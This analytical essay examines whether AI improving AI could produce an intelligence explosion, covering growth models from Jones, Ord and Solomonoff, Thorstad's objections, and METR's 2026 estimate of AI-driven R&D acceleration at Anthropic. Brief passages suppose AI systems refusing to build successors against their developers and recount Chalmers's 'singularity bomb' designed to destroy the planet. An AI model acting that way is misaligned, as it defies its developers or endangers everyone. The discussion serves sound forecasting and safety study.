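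Modellers can derive the exponent from a model of how research works, rather than choosing it to get the curve they want. The usual starting point is a general theory of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, technology A grows at the rate δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns to research.

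The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time often have the same ideas or spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 30%. With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential, so there can't be an explosion. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by population growth, which kept adding researchers.

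AI changes the result because the technology can do the research. Suppose AI systems do all of it, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they provide per unit of computing power. With C units of computing power, the total labour L is then C × A. Putting this into Jones's formula gives

δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant and can serve as k. The expression then simplifies to kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Better technology still makes the next idea harder to find, but it now also adds researchers.

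Whether r exceeds 1 therefore depends on whether λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 19%, and the model produces an explosion. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling lowers that rate by about 16%. This turns Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a comparison of two numbers that economists can try to estimate. Thorstad, among others, doubts that the returns are high enough for an explosion.

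Ord points out a limitation of the derivation. Because it defines A as efficiency, the model describes more and more AI labour of the same quality, which he calls a labour explosion. Chalmers's third premise was about machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and a very large number of human-level researchers isn't obviously the same thing. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But nobody has yet modelled this increase in intelligence, which is what Good was writing about.

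### Feedback that takes time

The growth equation also assumes that every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback takes time to travel around a loop. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl builds in steps, though they are too short to matter. In AI development, a loop that includes training a new model can take months, and one that includes inventing a new way to make chips can take decades.

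Ord's main result comes from including these delays in the model. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose it is fixed at one year, and each trip adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. A grows very fast but stays finite, because any given period contains only a limited number of trips and each trip adds a finite amount. If A instead grows continuously at the rate A², again starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one year.

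So capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the system completes infinitely many loops in that time. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many loops there are. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

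The first condition requires more than loop times that shrink towards zero. If the loops take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total still grows without limit, though slowly. A thousand loops take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If the first loop takes 1 year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop in which the length of the nth trip shrinks as 1/n, while each trip multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity at any finite date. He compares this with a loop whose length shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, while the nth trip adds only 1/n to A. If the first trip takes a year, A reaches infinity in about a century. The shortening of the loop produces the infinity, and the size of each improvement hardly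 matters.

In the standard equation, where A grows at the rate kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If each loop takes time, growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without reaching infinity, and Ord thinks we should expect this by default. Even without delays, a model in which A grows at the rate A × log A behaves this way. Kurzweil preferred that model because he found it hard to see how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

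A rising growth rate doesn't show that a quantity will reach infinity on some date. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that if the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite on every date. A modeller who knew only the standard equation might mistakenly announce a date for the singularity. Measurements over a limited range can't settle which kind of growth is under way, because the conditions for a singularity concern the whole future of the process. Growth that is too slow in one stretch can speed up later, and the feedback loop can stop getting shorter.

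### Solomonoff's series, with and without a floor

The best-known example of a shortening loop is the speed-doubling series in Chalmers's strict sense of "singularity". Authors usually credit it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), though his own model was more complicated. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the halving time drops to two years when AI systems add as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community. His equations also include spending on the machines and, depending on its level, reach infinity about 4.5 to 21.5 years after their starting point. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in a scientific model usually means that the equations are breaking down. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, because it had depended on a series of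 new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

In the simpler version, the designers run on the computers they improve, so successive doublings in speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. This meets the Zeno condition because each loop takes half as long as the last, and the boundlessness condition because the speed keeps doubling.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than half a year, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips however quickly the designers think. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, and then half a year each. At the four-year mark, where the original series reaches infinity, the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Because the doublings are no longer getting shorter, growth is now exponential, with speed quadrupling every year. At the ten-year mark, the computers are about 65,000 times as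 fast as at the start.

| Calendar time | Speed without a floor | Speed with a half-year floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 16 |
| 5 years | no value | 64 |
| 10 years | no value | 65,536 |

The two versions are identical for the first three and a half years, so during that time an observer could not tell them apart by the computers' speed alone. The observer would have to know how short the loop can get, which depends on factories and training runs.

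Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on the loop's length. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its own work. But that software is a small part of what makes a system capable, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He therefore suggests that progress in an explosion would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers manage, accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and the loop shortens, and settle at a much faster exponential rate when the loop can't get any shorter. Finally, it would level off at some limit.

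If loops can't shrink towards zero, the theorem rules out only the strict, infinite singularity. Growth can still be exponential, and that can be fast enough for Good's explosion. Speed that grows fourfold a year grows about a millionfold in a decade. Ord also notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a year would bring ten years of progress at the human rate.

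### The missing scale

All these equations treat A as a number, but it isn't clear what the number should measure. As Ord says, even people who believe that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. AI developers mostly measure how many tasks of various kinds a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, which would rank systems differently.

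Even an agreed ranking wouldn't show how far apart the systems are. Ord's example is chess, where the usual Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its progress is linear on the Elo scale. But every 100 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so it is equally correct to say that the program's odds are improving exponentially.

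The exponent r also depends on the scale used to measure A. If A grows at the rate kA, then r is 1, but the logarithm of A grows at the constant rate k, so r is 0 on that scale. Jafari and colleagues propose to detect runaway growth by estimating r from logged test scores. They claim that the estimate doesn't depend on how one rescales the individual error scores, but taking a logarithm can change it, as this example shows.

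If A grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so Ord thinks that a modeller asking only whether growth becomes infinite needn't choose between A and its logarithm. But on some pairs of scales, one measure goes to infinity while the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one task out of ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and eventually none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, while the success rate only rises from 90% to 100%. Ord suspects that the widely used "time horizon", which measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, has a similar weakness.

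Hutter makes the same point with a program that approaches perfect chess. Its intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, the program scores 10 when I is 0.9, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinity when I is 1. The second scale has a mathematical singularity even though the program has only got slightly better at chess.

Chalmers tries to state the argument without the concept of intelligence. He needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that we care about and that rises with it, such as some kind of reasoning. If programming ability explodes, the other ability will explode too. This replaces one hard question with several smaller ones that people can investigate. It also makes the importance of the explosion depend on which abilities rise with programming. Chalmers lists the abilities to do science,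 create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy. Better programming might improve our ability to do science and create weapons much more than our ability to bring about world peace and be happy.

### Does the scale already contain a goal?

The most influential formal definition of machine intelligence mentions goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions by psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They grant that a system without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequence. If A is intelligence in their sense, the causal model seems to have included a purpose from the start.

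In the formal version, the agent's purpose is to collect reward, a number that measures how good its situation is. The agent receives observations and a reward, then chooses an action. Its score in one environment is the reward it can expect to collect over time, and its intelligence is an average of its scores over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one does better than always guessing none, because one head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time.

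If the game rewarded wrong guesses instead, the player who always guesses "none" would become the better player, because that guess is wrong three quarters of the time. Neither player would have changed how they play, so the ranking depends on what the game rewards. In this sense a scale of intelligence does presuppose a goal, because performance can't be better or worse without some standard of success.

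But whoever designs the game chooses the standard. Legg and Hutter's definition applies to anything that produces actions, regardless of how it works inside. A machine that prints "one" every time, with no idea that it is playing a game, gets the same score as a person who has worked out the odds. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the machine has an agent purpose, a goal that it represents and acts on.

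Jafari and colleagues' measure works similarly. They define capability as a weighted combination of a system's performance on chosen tasks. Somebody has to pick the tasks and weights, and will presumably pick tasks that people want done. But once the scale is fixed, the score can rise for purely mechanical reasons.

Hutter's later paper makes the stronger claim that if rationality is reasoning towards a goal, "then there is no intelligence without goals". He finds it hard, perhaps impossible, to define rationality without a goal. A program that proves one true statement after another, with no priorities and no use for any of them, doesn't seem very intelligent to him. His claim is plausible for the machines in Good's argument, because designing a better machine takes many steps, and a system that couldn't keep working towards a result would probably fail. But the only goal it needs might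 be to finish the task it has been given, and Hutter's argument doesn't require it to want anything after that.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to goal-based definitions of intelligence because they start with an agent that already has a clear goal, and so leave out how agents and goals form. They think this process is itself a kind of intelligence, and that general intelligence begins with finding problems, well before solving them. A goal covering everything wouldn't help, because whatever the agent did to achieve one part would damage another.

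If they are right, a scale based on fixed goals could miss some of what matters about a machine that changes its goals as it develops. But their alternative doesn't provide another number for A, and they admit that nobody can ever speak clearly about the concept. This is a serious drawback for a growth model, which needs a quantity, and the available ways to get one involve deciding in advance what counts as success.

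A model of AI improving AI tracks progress in AI research. Modellers choose to plot that progress, rather than, for example, machines' ability to write poetry, because it serves a human purpose. In the model, the curve rises because of the number of researchers, the supply of ideas and the length of the feedback loop, not because of that purpose.

### What the equations leave open

The symbols in these models stand for capability, labour, computing power, duplicated effort, the difficulty of finding ideas and the time each pass around the loop takes, and none stands for a purpose. Solomonoff's model includes the money people spend as a given number, regardless of why they spend it.

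Motivation can affect the curve even though no symbol in the equation represents it. Ord's general condition for explosive growth requires the growth rate to stay above zero at every level of capability. If, in the example with r = 1.5, AI systems refuse to build successors once A reaches 10 and nobody else can build them, the curve rises as before for about sixteen months and then goes flat. The curve would be exactly the same if the electricity supply ran out at that level. A modeller can include either event by setting the growth rate to zero at 10, but has to learn from another source that it will happen. One could try to predict the refusal by studying how engineers trained the systems or by asking what the systems want, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either method.

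The models also don't cover what anyone does with the capability. When Chalmers turns from whether there will be an explosion to what it would bring, he adds a working assumption that AI systems have goals and preferences, which he concedes may be a sort of anthropomorphism. One of his examples is a machine that values scientific progress and builds successors that value it too. Another, in a footnote, is a "singularity bomb", a machine designed to value the destruction of the planet above all. Its second aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values, until one of them succeeds. Capability could grow along the same curve in both cases until the planet is destroyed.

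## How far the causal models support a forecast

The growth equations produce an explosion only for some values of their parameters, and Thorstad thinks the real values are very unlikely to be among them. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and disputes only the growth that defenders expect to follow. His objections concern the supply of ideas, slow steps in research, the physics of chips, and the link between computing power and intelligence. Both the forecast and these objections are about causes, not what a machine or its builders might want, so evidence about causes ought to be able to settle the dispute. Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, and much of the relevant evidence is newer.

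### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad argues that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have offered too little evidence for such an unusual claim. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Such growth can look well established and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known model from 1960 it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

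Population also shows how long the pattern can last. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, over the last million years, the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola. Forecasts based on that curve would have been accurate for most of the period but not at the end.

Thorstad also examines the evidence that defenders do offer. Chalmers pointed to the large difference between what Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. That is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also reflects skill at designing computers, which many people more intelligent than Turing lacked.

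In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves is the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I². He supports this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity kept doubling under roughly constant effort. But economists estimate that the research effort needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

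### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

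| Analysis | Pace of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

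Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the doubling was more than some informed people expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

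Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because METR measured one company over one year. The pace might also have doubled only once. If an index that used to rise 10 points a year now rises 20, and continues at 20, AI has sped up progress without setting off an explosion, in which the 20 would become 40. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could suggest a one-off jump, but that adding internal models makes a steeper slope the better reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That supports a lasting increase in speed, but METR would need a longer series to show that the slope will keep getting steeper.

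### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and later ones take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that handing the research to AI won't solve this, because the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents".

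Defenders mostly accept the point and include it in their models as β. If AI does the research, those models still give an explosion when λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, exceeds β.

Moore's law supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years multiplies transistor counts by about three million between 1971 and 2014, and an eighteenfold rise in research effort was enough to sustain that pace. With those numbers, Jones's formula gives a β only about a fifth of λ, well within the range that produces an explosion. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have risen about three-millionfold, far more than the eighteenfold rise that was enough.

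The comparison is crude, because transistors don't do research. But it means Thorstad can't reach his conclusion from falling research productivity alone. He also needs his later claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. The drug figures support him better, since productivity in drug research fell more than fortyfold without anything like a three-millionfold gain in medicine.

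Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, has estimated how much of AI's help with research is already lost to these effects. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

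On this estimate, a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress in capability. Thorstad's obstacles are therefore real and large, but they did not stop progress from accelerating. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with the tenfold figure, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. We would need to know λ and β to tell whether it compounds.

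Attempts to measure the returns directly have been inconclusive. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, defends the hypothesis using estimates from several kinds of software. A reader who checked the figures for linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, found a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. An explosion requires a value above 1, so the interval allows for either outcome.

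In the same discussion, the co-author and the reader disagreed about whether copies of an AI system can be treated as extra researchers. The co-author imagined a machine that duplicates a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first. The reader replied that the copies would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. The co-author is probably right about a few copies, but an intelligence explosion would involve millions, and nobody has data on how well they would work together.

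### Slow steps in research

The slowest part of an algorithm limits how fast the whole can run. If engineers made nine-tenths of its steps instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, it would run ten times as fast. If they made those steps only ten times faster, it would run about 5.3 times as fast. Thorstad expects AI research to have such slow steps, especially where it depends on mines, factories and power stations, and says that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. On this arithmetic, the bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further but leave it running at the higher speed, and research at ten times the old speed could still be very disruptive.

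*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

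Judgement might be the slow step. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good.

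Even AI systems that can work alone may not fully automate AI R&D. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses Tom Cunningham's point that autonomous AI researchers can still have diminishing returns. A company would then spend first on AI agents, to collect the improvements they can find cheaply, and then on people, to find the rest. Many models of an intelligence explosion assume complete automation, but while people can still find what the agents miss, the pace of progress depends partly on people.

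### Chips and algorithms

Hardware provides the clearest example of the physical objection. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually meet limits of this kind. Ord also expects growth to level off, so the two disagree mainly about how far away the limit is.

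Recent progress has depended less on hardware than the objection suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 computers this year takes six next year and one the year after. Efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, compared with two years for Moore's law.

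Algorithms could keep improving for some time after transistors stop shrinking, but they may have limits too. Researchers also need computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow this progress even if the models themselves needed less hardware. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Intelligence and its inputs

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which he finds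 hard to believe.

Some of this evidence depends on the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites defenders to produce a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and the time horizon is now an obvious candidate. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR researchers estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

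However, the difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of that time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a system can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty.

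Benchmarks also overstate how well AI does office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's performance in real work would lag its benchmark performance by about a year and a half at the current doubling rate. But at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October, which suggests that AI's ability to do real work is growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

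Thorstad also draws on scaling laws, which relate a model's inputs to its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. The relation is a power law with a small exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. However, a small cut in loss might bring a large gain in what the model can do. Kaplan points out that loss also doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning.

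Thorstad's claim of slow growth isn't well established for current AI, and neither is the claim that intelligence has exploded. The time horizon doesn't establish either claim, because a constant doubling time is only exponential growth, and whether growth is exponential at all depends on the choice of scale.

### A shorter explosion

*Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, accepting that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities enough in a short time to affect safety.

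I find no need for a hyperbola in this argument.

Suppose research runs at twice its old pace in the first year and four times in the second, and a bottleneck then holds it at five times. The first three years would then produce eleven years' worth of progress at the old pace. Thorstad would be right about the bottleneck, but governments and safety researchers would have only three years to deal with changes they might have expected over eleven.

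His objections are weakest against a short burst of growth, because most of them get stronger as growth continues. He says himself that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Growth can also be fast without accelerating. His example of a twenty-year wait for a thousandfold rise assumed a doubling every two years, but at a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rise takes three years. In that time, a 27-hour time horizon would become 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work. The trend might not last, and a thousandfold longer horizon isn't a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but the example shows how much the wait depends on the growth rate.

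Thorstad notes that the weaker hypothesis makes it harder to argue that a single AI system would come to dominate the world, because slower growth leaves more time for rivals to compete and for people to react. Ord thinks self-improvement could still widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. When progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as six months did before.

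Causal models therefore support forecasts of the near future fairly well. AI research has sped up, AI is probably the main reason, and further acceleration over the next year is plausible. The models are much less reliable for predicting whether this acceleration will become the explosion Good described, because that depends on returns far beyond the range anyone has measured. Forecasts of speed have the same weakness. METR's estimate of the current pace is uncertain by about a factor of two, while forecasts of where growth levels off could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

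### Would knowing the purposes help?

A forecaster who learned that a future AI system wanted above all to build a more intelligent successor would know that it was going to try, but not how many good ideas were left, how long the experiments would take, or how short the feedback loop could get. Drug companies wanted new drugs just as much in the 2000s as in the 1950s, but got less than a fortieth as many for the same money.

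If we know that a way around a bottleneck exists, we can reasonably predict that a capable system with a goal will find it, even if we don't know how. If chips are scarce, it will look for better algorithms, and if one line of research runs out, it will try another. Someone who thinks forecasts need purposes could answer that we can therefore expect AI to get past the bottlenecks here too. But we don't know whether a way around them exists, and a strong desire for faster progress is no evidence that it does.

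Most of the remaining uncertainty over whether an explosion happens, and how fast it goes, concerns research and physics. Longer measurements and access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted would reduce it. But the same measurements reveal little about what AI systems will do or what will happen to people. Thorstad points out that even the best-known argument for catastrophe depends on premises about what a superintelligent system would want, as well as on rapid growth.

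Purposes affect the growth forecast through its inputs, such as how a company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A growth model can use the current division, but predicting next year's means predicting what the company will decide. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

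## Human aims inside the growth curves

Every point on a graph of AI progress exists because a company decided to train a model. The graph shows the date and the score but not the decision, so a trend that depends on people's plans can look as mechanical as a cup of tea cooling. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes, often without noticing, that people will keep wanting what they want now. Moore's law is the best-documented trend of this kind, yet both sides of the singularity debate have treated it as a model of growth that doesn't depend on human aims.

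### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, published his observation that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He guessed that this would continue for ten more years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Nobody had planned around the trend before he described it, so planning can't explain its early part. One possible explanation is that smaller transistors were both cheaper and faster.

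Moore's law became a plan because the companies that supply chipmakers have to coordinate. Each new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software, and suppliers have to commit money to these years ahead. They need to finish at about the same time, since a supplier that is two years early has no customers and a late one delays everyone else. Moore's law gave them all a date to aim for. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published a joint roadmap that listed what each coming generation would require and flagged what nobody yet knew how to do.

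The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a trend like Moore's law can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who expect it to continue put their money and careers into continuing it, and neglect the alternatives. Moore later said much the same about his law.

The eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind each doubling fits this claim. Jones's formula implies that growth would have slowed if companies had kept their effort at the 1971 level. Instead, they increased it as each doubling got harder, much as a thermostat turns up the heating on a colder day. The curve is therefore regular partly because people acted to keep growth from slowing.

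But wanting a trend to continue isn't always enough. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach clock speeds of about 10 gigahertz, but it reached only 3.8 because the chips ran too hot. A forecaster in 2000 needed to know both what the industry intended and what was physically possible.

### Disagreement that data may not settle

Vinge and Kurzweil both treated Moore's law as a pattern for technology in general, and in 2021 Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything". Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about the philosophy and history of technological change, and much less about the technology itself.

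They find three questions underneath the dispute:

- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast technology, and how much history should the forecast draw on?
- Will innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up? If they do, the result is a singularity. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks win, technology stagnates.

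In their view, science could not prove an answer to any of these questions. Even forecasts that avoid curve-fitting can inherit an answer from their sources. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, and Fisher and Severini suspect that people who already took the singularity seriously were overrepresented among the experts who replied.

One of Fisher and Severini's cases is the long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil fits exponential curves to the history of technology, while Modis fits S-curves, which look similar until they begin to level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who fits an S-curve has already assumed the limit the curve is supposed to explain.

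The case also shows that facts can settle this kind of disagreement if somebody makes a definite forecast and waits. Their own January 2025 paper raised the possibility that self-improving AI would be a mirage, because systems trained on human behaviour might only replicate it. METR's later finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is strong evidence against that.

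Their thesis is more convincing at the far end of the curve, where there are no data and people rely on their general beliefs about history. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a prediction that better coal statistics would not have improved.

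### Davis on whose aims the forecast serves

Fisher and Severini attribute the belief in an inevitable singularity to people's philosophy, while Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, attributes it to their interests. He starts from social constructivism, the view that people always develop technologies to serve economic, political, cultural or personal agendas. On this view, describing general AI as the next step in evolution hides who is building it and why. Davis argues that technology companies seek an authority over social life that no government can check, and that their executives want to escape death.

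Davis uses "the Singularity" to mean the merger of human minds with machines, not Good's explosion, which makes his target much narrower. Chalmers's three premises don't mention a merger, so they could all be true regardless of how billionaires feel about dying. A forecast can also serve the forecaster and be correct. A drug company profits if people believe its drug works, and a clinical trial may show that it does. In 2021, Davis thought general AI was a distant possibility, and he counted language understanding among the things existing AI lacked, a judgement that looks weaker now.

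His premise about agendas still holds. If companies' aims drive the development of AI, the curve will continue only while those aims last or others replace them. Karpf (2026) argues similarly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that emerging technologies go where the money is, that regulation can change where the money is, and that nothing about the future of AI is therefore inevitable. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, extends the charge of self-interest to warnings about AI, and accuses research institutes close to the industry of helping it by spreading speculation about AI's dangers.

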